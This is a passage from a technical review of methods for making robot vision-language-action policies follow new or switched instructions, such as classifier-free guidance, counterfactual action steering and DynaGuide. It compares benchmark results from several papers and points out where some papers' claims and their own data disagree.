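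Lifshitz and colleagues found that the fine-tuned policy often ignored its instruction and acted as it had before fine-tuning. They therefore masked the goal in 10% of training examples and, at run time, combined the logits (the unnormalized log-probabilities of the actions) as (1 + λ)f_goal − λf_free. For discrete actions such as key presses, this applies the reweighting formula exactly and can't overshoot the way extrapolated positions can. They report that a higher guidance scale λ significantly improved performance, and they call guidance essential to it. The finished agent reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks and cost about $60 in compute to train.

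*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid et al., 2023) found that guidance made policies worse. Its method dropped the observation instead of a goal, so the unconditional prediction was an average over every situation in the data. In one test, a simulated claw machine, the agent sees several toys and chooses a point to grab. As the guidance scale rose, the agent increasingly chose points specific to the current picture and neglected more common choices that would also have worked. In a simulated robot-control task, guidance also favored less common trajectories and reduced overall performance.

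A goal-free policy still sees the scene, so guidance on the goal doesn't penalize every ordinary motion in this way. But the ratio in the formula favors distinctive actions whichever input is dropped. Suppose demonstrators reach the blue block by a left-hand path 80% of the time and a right-hand path 20% of the time, and always take the left-hand path to the red block. If both goals are equally common, the goal-free policy goes left 90% of the time. When the goal is the blue block, the ratio is 0.89 for the left-hand path and 2 for the right-hand path, and at ω = 3 the robot goes right 56% of the time. Both paths lead to the blue block, so the robot still reaches its goal, but it now favors the path with fewer demonstrations, where it is probably less skilled.

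### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues designed Counterfactual Action Guidance for VLAs and applied it to finished action chunks. Its two versions get the goal-free prediction from different sources. The training-free version runs the same VLA a second time without the instruction. The other version uses a separate vision-only model, trained on the same demonstrations without instructions. Training this model for LIBERO takes about three hours on eight H100 GPUs. Neither version changes the VLA's weights, so both avoid the loss of responsiveness that the researchers found after training with language dropout.

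They tested both versions with goal swaps on LIBERO-CF. Besides the three VLAs they had used to demonstrate the problem, they included X-VLA, a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters. The averages over the four suites, in percent of trials, were:

| Policy | Guidance | Touched the named object | Completed the instructed task | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | none | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
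| π0.5 | training-free | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5 | vision-only model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| π0 | none | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0 | training-free | 31.9 | 9.6 | 27.6 |
| π0 | vision-only model | 37.3 | 10.4 | 25.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | training-free | 5.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | vision-only model | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |
| X-VLA | none | 37.3 | 13.8 | 39.3 |
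| X-VLA | training-free | 39.7 | 19.5 | 42.6 |
| X-VLA | vision-only model | 41.0 | 17.1 | 31.1 |

Guidance raised the grounding rate of every policy, and with 50 trials on each of 50 tasks, most of these gains are too large to be due to chance. But it reduced completions of the usual task much more than it increased completions of the instructed one. With the vision-only model, π0.5 completed the usual task 24.7 points less often and the instructed task only 8.5 points more often. In most of the remaining cases, the robot presumably completed neither. For OpenVLA-OFT, guidance nearly halved completions of the usual task, while success on the instructed task stayed near 2%.

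The improvement varied widely between suites. For π0.5 with the vision-only model, it was largest on CF-Object, where the instruction names a different object in the scene. Grounding there rose from 11.4% to 34.0% and success from 5.8% to 18.0%. On CF-OOD, whose objects don't appear in the fine-tuning data, the robot went for the unfamiliar object more often (grounding rose from 20.7% to 36.4%) but still seldom completed the task (success rose from 6.9% to 10.3%).

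The separate model probably does better in most cases because it captures the policy's habits more accurately. An empty instruction may make a VLA fine-tuned with instructions malfunction, as it seemed to do with π0, and steering away from the resulting faulty actions doesn't necessarily move the robot toward the goal. X-VLA is an exception and succeeded more often with the training-free version. Fang and colleagues write that this version also reduced X-VLA's completions of the usual task, but in their results the average rose by 3.3 points.

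Developers can train the vision-only model with fewer resources by using LoRA. Fang and colleagues compared LoRA with full training for π0.5 on two suites, CF-Spatial and CF-Long, and found similar grounding rates on both. The success rate on CF-Spatial was 27.7% with LoRA and 31.6% with full training, and the rates on CF-Long were almost equal.

### Guidance on a real arm

For real-robot trials, Fang and colleagues built eight scenes with three possible tasks each. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and one demonstration of each other task, but included none for two objects meant to be unfamiliar. They then ran each instruction ten times, with and without guidance from a vision-only model.

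The reported gains average 9.4 points in grounding and 17.2 points in success. These averages cover six scenes and include the well-practiced tasks, where the policy had little room to improve. On the 16 less-practiced tasks in all eight scenes, the robot went for the right target in 104 of 160 trials without guidance and 129 with it. It completed the task in 61 of those trials without guidance and 92 with it. On the well-practiced tasks, it succeeded in 62 of 80 trials without guidance and 66 with it, so guidance caused no visible drop in success.

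The effect varied greatly between scenes. When the instruction was to put a cup on a plate or in a basket, the robot usually headed for the right destination even without guidance, but it succeeded in only 4 of 20 trials. With guidance it succeeded in 13, which suggests that guidance can also help a policy carry out a goal it is already following. When three identical cups stood in a row and the instruction named the left or right one, guidance made little difference. The robot went for the named cup in 7 of 20 trials with guidance and 5 without, and still usually took the middle one. The paper's text reports a 16.6-point improvement in grounding on spatial tasks, but the trial counts for the two spatial scenes give an improvement of only 5 points.

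One long task resembled telling the robot to stop partway through a learned sequence. The robot had been trained on 20 demonstrations of putting an apple on a tray and then a banana. Told to put only the apple on the tray, it stopped after the apple in 2 of 10 trials without guidance and 7 of 10 with it, a large improvement, though from few trials. Guidance didn't help with the other long tasks. When asked for the banana first, the robot succeeded five times without guidance and four times with it, and its success at pouring a less-practiced drink stayed at 8 of 20. Fang and colleagues say that both grounding and success improved across all the long tasks, but these counts contradict that.

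### Guidance or another demonstration

A developer who wants the robot to perform a neglected task could also record more demonstrations of it. Fang and colleagues compared these options on four tasks, which were taking the left cup, taking the right cup, putting a cup on a plate and putting it in a basket. They trained the policy with zero, one or two demonstrations of each, alongside the usual 20 of the dominant task. The total successes out of 40 trials were:

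| Demonstrations per task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Without demonstrations, the robot succeeded only on the plate task. It failed all 30 trials on the other three tasks, both with and without guidance. With one demonstration, guidance more than doubled the number of successes. Adding a second demonstration instead of guidance produced slightly more successes, 22 compared with 20, and using both produced more still.

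An extra demonstration requires a person to steer the robot and a developer to retrain the policy, while guidance requires more computing at every decision. In these trials, generating a 15-step action chunk took 80 milliseconds without guidance, 127 with the training-free version and 133 with the vision-only version. The delay less than doubled because both predictions ran in parallel. The vision-only version also keeps a second model in memory, which raised memory use from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes.

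### Residual Semantic Steering

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method called Residual Semantic Steering, which combines guidance with training on instructions reworded by a language model. The guidance uses the same formula as classifier-free guidance, with a steering coefficient in place of ω. According to the paper, it differs from the original in its purpose, which is to suppress visual bias rather than improve sample quality.

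They support the formula with a linear argument. Suppose that the score a policy gives an action is the sum of a visual term and a language term:

S(s, g) = W_v·φ(s) + W_g·ψ(g)

where φ(s) and ψ(g) are embeddings of the observation and the instruction, and W_v and W_g are weights. If an empty instruction has the embedding ψ = 0, the goal-free score is just W_v·φ(s), and guidance gives

S_ω = W_v·φ(s) + ω·W_g·ψ(g)

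Guidance therefore multiplies the weight of the language term relative to the visual term by ω. Zhan and colleagues assume that the visual weights are much larger than the language weights in VLAs, and that ω > 1 restores the balance.

The argument explains why guidance strengthens the instruction's influence, but it doesn't show that the stronger influence is the right one. An additive instruction has the same weakness as a goal vector concatenated to the state, since it can't direct the gripper to the blue block wherever the block is. Products of language and vision could do this, but Zhan and colleagues leave them out as negligible. The actual method amplifies these products because they are part of the difference between the two predictions, so it can do more than its derivation implies. The visual term stays at full strength whatever the value of ω, so guidance outweighs the visual bias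 without removing it.

Most of the experiments measured how often the robot still completed an ordinary LIBERO task when its instruction was corrupted or reworded, so they didn't test whether it could follow a new goal. With the instruction left blank, the version of π0.5 that used steering succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 50.1% for the original. The steered version succeeded in 99.4% of trials on LIBERO-Object without being told which object to pick up. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, it succeeded in 10.8%, which is about chance.

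Guidance can't explain this improvement, because with a blank instruction the predictions with and without the instruction are the same, which leaves no difference to amplify. The results also barely depended on ω. The improvement more likely comes from the fine-tuning, which may have included examples with blank instructions, as in goal dropout. It isn't an improvement in obedience, because the robot is performing its usual task when nobody has asked for it. Zhan and colleagues warn that their method may make a robot hesitate when it receives a vague command such as "do something". But in their results, π0.5 completed the original task under that command in 69.1% of trials with steering and 46.9% without.

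Another of their experiments comes closer to a new goal. They removed two tasks from the LIBERO-Goal training set, trained π0.5 on the rest, and then adapted it to the missing tasks with a few demonstrations. The objects in those tasks still appeared in the training set, but not in these combinations. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Adaptation | Original π0.5 | With steering | With reworded instructions |
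|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 27 | 17 | 28 |
| 100 steps | 31 | 29 | 42 |
| 1,000 steps | 91 | 98 | 97 |

Steering didn't help until the policy had largely learned the tasks. Training on reworded instructions helped more at 100 steps, although it adds no new actions.

### Choosing the scale

A larger ω moves the policy further from its habitual actions but makes its movements less accurate. Fang and colleagues tried several values and chose ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, then used the same value for X-VLA. OpenVLA-OFT needed ω = 3, which fits its heavier reliance on the scene. They chose the values that gave the best manipulation performance, apparently on the same kind of tasks they report. Developers who can't test the instructions users will give should therefore expect somewhat smaller gains.

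Zhan and colleagues measured what guidance costs when the instruction is the usual one. The average success rates on the four standard LIBERO suites, in percent, were:

| ω | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| original policy | 94.15 | 95.15 |
| 1.25 | 92.45 | 97.40 |
| 1.5 | 90.65 | 96.65 |
| 2 | 89.50 | 96.70 |
| 3 | 81.95 | 96.45 |

π0 lost 12 points at ω = 3, while π0.5 lost nothing. The most obvious explanation is that π0.5's predictions with and without the instruction are close together on these tasks, so that even a large ω changes the action only a little. A developer can't assume that a scale that is harmless for one policy will be harmless for another.

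A high guidance scale also makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the instruction. When Zhan and colleagues masked each word with 40% probability, π0 completed the original task in 61.0% of trials at ω = 1.25 but only 25.8% at ω = 3. They attribute the drop to the policy relying too strongly on unreliable language. Guidance amplifies the policy's response to an instruction even when the instruction is garbled.

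One remedy for overshooting is to keep the guided direction but limit its size. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a VLA with optional guidance and warns that a large scale can cause overly aggressive motion. After combining the two predictions at a denoising step, its developers rescale the result to the length of the goal-conditioned prediction:

v_rescaled = v_ω · ‖v_goal‖ / ‖v_ω‖

If the numbers in the two-block example were predicted directions, rescaling would turn −1.2 into −0.2. The movement would still be toward blue, but no larger than the one the policy predicted before guidance. This prevents the wild movement but also makes the correction smaller.

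### Better success for other reasons

Guidance can raise a robot's success rate without making it follow instructions more closely. Park and colleagues proposed Action Coherence Guidance and used ordinary guidance on the instruction as a baseline. Their method applies the same arithmetic but keeps the instruction in both predictions. For the second prediction, it disrupts some of the network's attention layers so that each action in a chunk is predicted without regard to the others, which makes the motion jerky. Guidance then steers away from the jerky motion.

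They tested both kinds of guidance on GR00T-N1, an earlier version of Nvidia's VLA, in two simulated benchmarks and on two tasks with a small real arm. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Method | RoboCasa | DexMimicGen | Strawberries | Tic-tac-toe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 32.6 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 38.3 | 38.8 |
| Guidance on the instruction | 35.0 | 41.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 42.5 |
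| Action Coherence Guidance | 39.3 | 44.0 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 53.6 |

Guidance on the instruction added 3.7 points on average, and the improvements in simulation were about the size of the variation between runs. Smoother motion added almost 15 points. Park and colleagues conclude that coherent action matters more for manipulation than strengthening the goal does. That holds for their tests, which only included tasks the robot had trained on. They also trained a separate policy for each of the two real-world tasks, so neither policy needed the instruction to distinguish between them. Guidance on the instruction still raised success by 5 to 6 points, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with choosing the right goal.

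### When there is nothing to amplify

Guidance multiplies the difference between the policy's predictions with and without the goal. If both are 0.9 in the two-block example, the guided action is 0.9 at every scale. OpenVLA-OFT comes close to this case. It completes the LIBERO-Object tasks about equally often with and without an instruction. When Fang and colleagues named a different object in those scenes, it still touched the usual one in almost every trial. Training-free guidance left the grounding rate on those swaps at about 2%, even with ω = 3. Using a vision-only model raised the rate to 3.8%, but no version completed any instructed task in that suite.

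Lian and colleagues found similar success rates with and without instructions on RoboCasa, which suggests that policies may often predict similar actions in both cases but doesn't prove it. The same problem can arise within an episode, once the gripper is so close to the red block that the image reveals the original goal.

This makes guidance harder to assess for mid-episode switches. The policy computes new predictions for every action chunk, so a changed instruction would take effect at the next chunk. But Fang and colleagues kept the same instruction throughout each episode. If the goal-free prediction continues the old task at the moment of the switch, guidance steers away from that task. If both the goal-free and goal-conditioned predictions continue it, guidance can't help. An operator who knows the old goal could subtract the prediction for that goal instead of the goal-free one.

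The goal can change a policy's prediction without improving it. If the instruction "blue" moves the prediction from 0.9 to 1.1, away from the blue block, guidance moves it further away. And when the policy lacks the skill, guidance can bring the gripper to the right object without enabling the policy to do anything there. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance alone can't create a skill that is entirely absent. Their three tasks with no demonstrations and no successes are consistent with this limit, as is the small gain in success on CF-OOD.

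Some researchers avoid the first problem by taking the difference from somewhere other than the policy's response to its goal input. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, compute it directly from demonstrations. For a finite set of recorded actions, an explicit formula gives the direction a diffusion policy should follow at each denoising step, so there is no network to train. They evaluate this formula once on the demonstrations that satisfy a condition c and once on all of them, and add the difference to the trained policy's own prediction:

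guided direction = network(a | s) + w·[data(a | s, c) − data(a | s)]

Here w sets the strength of guidance, and "network" and "data" stand for the directions from the trained policy and from the formula. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, this method made the pusher go clockwise around the head of the T. The guided policy did nearly as well at the task as the original, which went either way. The trained network had no input for this goal, so it couldn't have learned to ignore one. However, the method needs demonstrations that satisfy the goal in similar states, and the experiment used the block's measured position instead of camera images.

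In *RA-DP*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the goal term with the gradient of a loss function that a developer writes, such as a penalty for coming close to an obstacle. They argue that classifier-free guidance fails on conditions that were absent from training, whereas their method works with any goal that has a differentiable loss. This criticism is too broad for language instructions, since guidance made π0.5 reach more often for objects outside its fine-tuning data. But guidance does depend on the network already responding sensibly to the new goal. A written loss removes that requirement and suits goals like avoiding a region, but it would be much harder to write one for "put the mushroom in the pot".

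Guidance can also be applied to inputs other than the goal. *TAG* (Zhou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the camera image, making the second prediction from a copy with the target object erased. The difference between the two predictions reflects how much seeing the target affects the action, so using it for guidance could help a robot that gets distracted by clutter. This helps the robot follow the instruction only if the system has already identified the target object from that instruction.

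## Steering away from a competing goal

Classifier-free guidance pushes a policy away from what it would do without a goal. But when the goal changes mid-episode, the robot is usually drawn toward a specific competing task, such as the one it was already doing or another that passes through the same place. *DeRail* proposes Counterfactual Action Steering, which queries the policy with the instructions for those competing tasks and steers the robot away from the actions the policy returns.

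### When the gripper is already at the old object

As a task proceeds, the instruction becomes less useful for predicting the next action in the training data. For example, once the gripper is just above the red block, almost no demonstration turns toward the blue block.

Success therefore falls as the switch comes later. On LIBERO-Goal-Switch, the version of LIBERO-Goal that *DeRail* uses for mid-episode switches, π0.5's success rate drops from 90.0% with a switch at step 10 to 34.4% at step 25 and 17.8% at step 60.

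A second benchmark, CALVIN-Custom-Switch, has three colored blocks and a button. The experimenters fine-tuned each policy on 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks. They placed the arm partway along a path to one object and gave the policy the instruction for another. π0.5 succeeded in 23.3% of trials from early positions (steps 9 to 15 of a 30-step path), 5.8% from middle ones (15 to 21) and 0.8% from late ones (21 to 27). The policy never received the instruction for the first object, so the arm's position was enough to cause the failures without a plan left over from an earlier instruction.

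Another experiment tested which visual cue was responsible. When OpenVLA-OFT was partway to a bowl, the experimenters changed its instruction to "remain still". It lifted the bowl anyway in all 20 trials, and in 17 of 20 when they masked everything in the images except the robot and the bowl. It never lifted the bowl when they froze both cameras on their first images. The gripper's position relative to the bowl therefore seems to be the main cue, although frozen cameras would make grasping difficult for any policy.

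The new goal still reaches the network in these states. The experimenters compared π0.5's activations under four instructions at step 10 and at step 25, when the gripper was close to a wine bottle. In the language model's output, activations differed between instructions 95% as much at step 25 as at step 10. At the action expert's first denoising step, they differed only 16% as much. These figures come from one trajectory, but a second showed the same pattern, and the result agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that policies encode goals they don't act on.

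*DeRail* calls the failure "trajectory hijacking", which covers both completing the wrong task and merely drifting toward it. When switches on the CALVIN tasks failed, π0.5 completed some other task only 14.6% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT only 17.5%. The remaining failures could come from drift or from a lack of skill, and *DeRail* doesn't report grounding rates that would help separate the two.

### Training a robot to stop

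Stopping takes almost no skill, so it tests responsiveness to the instruction more cleanly. The experimenters fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 100 recordings labeled "remain still", in which the arm held its position for 20 steps at various places in the workspace. They then started each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and changed the instruction to "remain still" at one of five moments between steps 5 and 25.

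After 20 more steps, the gripper was on average 7.1 cm from its position at the switch. After 100 steps it was 23.2 cm away, and more than 10 cm away in all 50 trials.

This training closely resembles the counterfactual relabeling one would use to teach stopping, but it evidently wasn't enough here. The gripper was open in every stationary recording, and the experimenters don't report whether the policy learned to hold still even from the recorded positions. The policy may never have learned the instruction, or may have learned it but not applied it mid-task.

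### Subtracting the competing action

Counterfactual Action Steering first finds the competing tasks. It stores the gripper positions from demonstrations of every candidate task. At each decision after the switch, it computes d_j, the average distance from the gripper's current position to the 30 nearest stored positions for task j. Any task other than the new goal counts as competing if its d_j is below a threshold, 10 cm by default in simulation.

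The method then queries the policy with the new instruction and with the instruction for each competing task, using the same camera images. It combines the resulting action chunks as

a = a_goal + Σⱼ wⱼ(a_goal − aⱼ), with wⱼ = min(λ/dⱼ, 0.6)

so closer tasks receive larger weights. With the default λ of 0.03, the weight is 0.3 for a task 10 cm away and reaches its cap of 0.6 at 5 cm. The correction applies to the arm's movement, while the command to open or close the gripper comes directly from the new instruction.

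In the two-block example, the policy's action was 0.2 under the instruction "blue", with red at +1 and blue at −1. Suppose that it is 0.95 under "red". With a weight of 1, steering gives

0.2 + 1 × (0.2 − 0.95) = −0.55

which moves the gripper to blue's side. With the capped weight of 0.6, the result is −0.25, which is still on the correct side.

Goal-free guidance of the same strength (ω = 2) would give −0.5, almost the same result, because the goal-free prediction at this table is 0.9, close to the action for red. The methods differ more when the goal-free prediction blends several tasks. If it were 0.4, goal-free guidance would give 0 and leave the gripper midway between the blocks. Competing instructions also have the advantage that the policy was trained on them, whereas an empty instruction can make it malfunction. But if the policy predicts 0.95 under both "blue" and "red", the difference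 is zero, so steering has no effect.

### Results on five policies

The table shows percentage success rates without and with steering. Each LIBERO figure comes from 90 trials, one for every ordered pair of different tasks, and each CALVIN figure comes from 240 trials.

| Policy | LIBERO, step 10 | LIBERO, step 25 | CALVIN, early | CALVIN, middle | CALVIN, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 → 65.6 | 12.2 → 15.6 | 11.3 → 25.4 | 5.4 → 13.8 | 0.0 → 4.6 |
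| π0 | 72.2 → 77.8 | 13.3 → 23.3 | 22.1 → 73.8 | 6.7 → 45.4 | 0.0 → 20.4 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 → 96.7 | 34.4 → 44.4 | 23.3 → 77.1 | 5.8 → 54.6 | 0.8 → 14.2 |
| FastWAM | 82.2 → 93.3 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 16.7 → 49.6 | 0.4 → 19.6 | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4 → 96.7 | 58.9 → 65.6 | 25.0 → 40.0 | 9.6 → 25.0 | 0.0 → 17.1 |

Steering raised the success rate of every policy in every condition. The largest gains came on CALVIN, where π0.5 went from 5.8% to 54.6% in the middle range. In the latest range, π0.5 still succeeded in only 14.2% of trials, and FastWAM hardly improved. The gains on LIBERO were smaller, and some are within the noise for 90 trials. In a repeat of the step-25 test with five random seeds, π0.5 averaged 34.0% success without steering and 44.4% with it.

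The objects in the main CALVIN test stayed near fixed places, so the gripper's position revealed the task. In a variant with blocks placed anywhere on the table, π0.5's success in the middle range was 22.5% without steering and 50.4% with it. Success without steering was higher than in the main test, which would fit with a fixed layout making switching harder, but the variant also used twice as many demonstrations.

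In a real-robot test, experimenters fine-tuned π0 on 50 demonstrations each of lifting a red block and a blue block, then switched the instruction from one block to the other at step 20 or 30. The robot lifted the newly named block in 22 of 80 trials without steering and 52 of 80 with it. Because the training data was balanced, the instruction provided a full bit of information about which block to lift before the arm moved, yet the policy still often failed to follow the new instruction once the arm was moving.

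Larger movements alone don't produce these gains. For π0 in the middle CALVIN range, multiplying the action for the new instruction by 1.5, 2 or 3 lowered success from 6.7% to 2.9% or less, and reversing the steering correction lowered it to zero. Rescaling the steered action to its original length kept most of the benefit: success was 42.5%, compared with 45.4% for full steering.

### What to subtract

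A source-only variant of the method needs no stored demonstrations. It subtracts the action for the old instruction with a fixed weight and ignores all other tasks. In the same CALVIN test, it succeeded in 35.4% of trials, compared with 23.3% when the actions for all tasks except the new goal were subtracted. Subtracting all of them probably did worse because it also pushed the arm away from tasks that weren't interfering. Both figures use the best of five weights tried on this test, so they may be slightly too high.

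*DeRail* also compares steering with Fang and colleagues' training-free guidance, which subtracts the prediction without an instruction, and with Policy Contrastive Decoding, or PCD. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, designed PCD to make policies less sensitive to incidental features such as lighting and background. It keeps the instruction fixed and changes the image:

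π*(a | s, g) ∝ π(a | s, g) · [π(a | s, g) / π(a | ŝ, g)]^α

Here ŝ is a copy of the image with the task's objects erased and the gaps filled in, and α sets the strength. The ratio favors actions that depend on seeing those objects, much as TAG does.

PCD works well for its original purpose. On nine simulated tasks with fixed instructions, it raised average success from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. Wu and colleagues report that on six real tasks it roughly doubled π0's success rate but increased completion time by 24%.

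These are the average success rates on LIBERO-Goal-Switch over switches at steps 10, 15, 20 and 25, in percent:

| Policy | No steering | PCD | Guidance without instruction | Action steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 21.9 | not tested | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| π0 | 36.9 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 47.5 |
| π0.5 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 67.8 | 72.2 |

PCD made almost no difference. After a switch from red to blue, PCD erases the blue block, but the gripper is still next to the red block in both the original and edited images. If the policy continues toward red whether or not the blue block is visible, the two predictions agree and PCD has no difference to amplify. Goal-free guidance gave π0.5 about half the benefit of action steering and gave the other two policies none. Guidance can therefore help after a mid-episode switch, but subtracting specific competing tasks helped more reliably.

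### Training on steered runs

Steering can also generate training data. The experimenters ran policies with steering, kept the successful runs and fine-tuned the original policy on the part of each run after the switch, labeled with the new instruction. They then tested the policy without steering. As a control, they fine-tuned it on the same number of successful runs collected without steering. The results for π0.5, in percent, were:

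| Test | Original policy | Trained on unsteered runs | Trained on steered runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, step 25 | 34.4 | 48.9 | 52.2 |
| LIBERO, step 30 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| CALVIN, early | 23.3 | 32.5 | 57.1 |
| CALVIN, middle | 5.8 | 8.3 | 23.8 |

The added training runs came from switches at step 25 on LIBERO and from early positions on CALVIN, so the other two rows test later switches than any in that data. On LIBERO at step 25, most of the gain came from training on switches, with or without steering. Steered runs had a clearer advantage on the later switches and on CALVIN.

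Part of that advantage comes from steering's successful examples of harder switches. A policy practicing without steering can learn only from switches it already completes, a limitation that ReSteer's practice stage shares. To measure the effect of run quality separately, the experimenters collected 223 pairs of successful LIBERO runs. Each pair had one steered and one unsteered run, with the same starting state and the same new goal. Over switches at steps 25 to 40, π0.5 succeeded in 41.9% of trials after training on the steered runs and 34.2% after training on the unsteered ones. The steered runs were 13% shorter and, in the published examples, had fewer missed grasps.

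A second round of training, on steered runs with switches at step 40, improved success on switches that came later still. With switches at step 60, success rose from 17.8% for the original π0.5 to 28.9% after one round and 37.8% after two. *DeRail*'s own adaptation of ReSteer reached 30.0% with similar amounts of added data.

Training may also help where steering can't. In published examples, the original policy's actions were nearly the same under four different instructions. After two rounds of training, the actions for those instructions pointed in clearly different directions.

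### Steering by predicted outcomes

Action steering relies on the policy to respond at least slightly to its instruction. Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, avoid this requirement by steering a goal-free diffusion policy with a separate dynamics model. This model takes the current image and a candidate action chunk and predicts an embedding ẑ of the image that would result. The operator supplies pictures of desired outcomes, with embeddings zᵢ⁺, and optionally of undesired ones, with embeddings zⱼ⁻. The method scores the prediction by

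D = log Σᵢ exp(−‖ẑ − zᵢ⁺‖²/σ) − log Σⱼ exp(−‖ẑ − zⱼ⁻‖²/σ)

where σ controls how strongly the closest pictures dominate. At each denoising step, the gradient of D with respect to the action shifts the action toward the desired outcomes and away from the undesired ones.

With one picture of each kind, the score D reduces to the squared distance from the undesired outcome minus the squared distance from the desired one, divided by σ. If the embedding were the gripper's position x on the two-block line, D would equal −4x/σ when blue is desired and red is undesired. D would keep rising as the gripper moved past the blue block, and only the policy's learned behavior would stop the arm from overshooting. Du and Song found ordinary distances more stable than squared ones. In this example, a score based on ordinary distances stops rising at the blue block, which may partly explain the added stability.

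DynaGuide was tested in the CALVIN simulator, which has a desk with a drawer, a door, a switch and a button. Given pictures from successful demonstrations, it produced the desired behavior in 70% of trials on average, about nine times as often as the unsteered policy. An ordinary goal-conditioned policy that received such a picture as input was nearly perfect.

The ranking reversed when the pictures showed the target part in the right position but the robot and other objects in random positions. The goal-conditioned policy succeeded less than 10% of the time on average, and DynaGuide succeeded 5.4 times as often. Du and Song explain that such pictures are unfamiliar inputs for the goal-conditioned policy, while their own policy never receives them. DynaGuide also had more information. It compared its predictions with 20 pictures at once, while the goal-conditioned policy received only one,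 and its dynamics model was trained on a larger dataset.

DynaGuide was also nearly perfect at avoiding undesired outcomes while successfully doing something else. Sampling five action chunks from the policy and choosing the one with the best score worked less well. When the agent is close to an object, the policy may propose only one behavior, so choosing among its proposals can't avoid that behavior. A late switch creates the same difficulty. In one illustration from a two-dimensional task, an agent is almost touching a yellow square when guidance redirects it to a blue one. However, the experiments didn't change the desired outcome during an episode, so they don't show how well DynaGuide handles such a switch.

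### Costs and ordinary episodes

Action steering added an average of 0.6 policy queries per decision for π0 on CALVIN. Decision time rose from 102 to 157 milliseconds, though running the queries in parallel could reduce this. PCD took 788 milliseconds because π0 doesn't output action probabilities, so PCD must estimate them from many sampled actions. DynaGuide repeats each denoising step four times and requires a dynamics model, which took one or two days to train on a single consumer graphics card.

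The full version of action steering also needs a list of tasks that might interfere and demonstrations of each. If a task is missing from the list, steering won't keep the arm from moving toward it. The source-only variant needs only the old instruction, which the system already has. Steering also makes the commanded motion less smooth. In successful LIBERO runs with π0.5, commanded movement changed 37% to 40% more from one step to the next with steering than without.

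The effect on episodes without a switch is less clear. The experimenters turned steering on only after the instruction changed. They also generated 80 CALVIN trials per range in which the instruction matched the task already under way, but they didn't report the results. If steering were always on, it could push the arm away from a neighboring task that starts with the same movements as the requested one.

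The closest available test started the robot in 42 positions near the demonstrations of a few LIBERO-Goal tasks and requested all ten tasks from each position. Steering raised π0.5's average success from 74.0% to 78.6% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 25.5% to 39.5%. Some of the requests were presumably for the nearby tasks. Steering could have lowered success on those, but not by enough to cancel its gains on the others.

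After self-training, the policy runs without any steering to turn on or off. After two rounds of training on steered runs from similar starting positions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.6% of ordinary LIBERO-Goal trials, compared with a published 97.9% for the official version. The second round also included the original demonstrations, which probably helped the policy keep its usual skills.

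## Whether the gains carry over to new kinds of goal

In most of the tests so far, the new goal was close to something in the training data. In *DeRail*'s mid-episode switches, for example, both the old and the new instruction named trained tasks. Goals can also be new in ways that make other demands on a policy. At a table where training always asked for the red block, an operator might say:

- "Pick up the blue block", a task the robot learned at other tables.
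- "Pick up the stapler", which names an object absent from training.
- "Grab the azure cube", a new wording for a familiar task.
- "Approach the blue block from the left", which also specifies how to move.
- "Don't move", or nothing at all.

Progress on one of these kinds of goal may not bring progress on the others. With unfamiliar objects, for instance, guidance made π0.5 reach for the named object more often but hardly improved its success.

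### Selecting a trained behavior

Policies can follow a goal swap very well when training covered both tasks in the same scene. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-Goal, starting each episode from one task's initial state but giving the instruction for another. The two versions completed the instructed task in 92.0% and 96.0% of 200 episodes. With an empty instruction, they completed that same task in only 3.0% and 5.0%. In Jiang and colleagues' swaps on LIBERO-Object, GR00T N1.7 nearly always went to the original object. The training data probably explains the difference, because only LIBERO-Goal pairs one layout with many tasks.

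A policy could do this well by using the goal only as a label. Suppose it has learned K behaviors, and a function k(g) assigns every instruction to one of them:

π(a | s, g) = π_k(g)(a | s)

On the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, this policy could pass every swap between trained tasks, and its first actions could carry up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the goal, the maximum for ten instructions. But it would also respond to "eat the cream cheese" with one of the ten trained behaviors, and it couldn't adjust a behavior when an instruction adds "from the left". Neither mutual information nor swaps between trained tasks can distinguish it from a policy that acts on the content of its instructions.

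### New wordings

Paraphrases test how well k(g) extends to new sentences. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, wrote 4,092 paraphrases of the LIBERO-Goal instructions, varying the verb, the name of the object and the form of the sentence. "Turn on the stove" became "turn on the cooktop", for example, or the hint "the stove is still off". Six of the seven policies they tested had these success rates, in percent:

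| Policy | Original wording | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9 | 64.7 |
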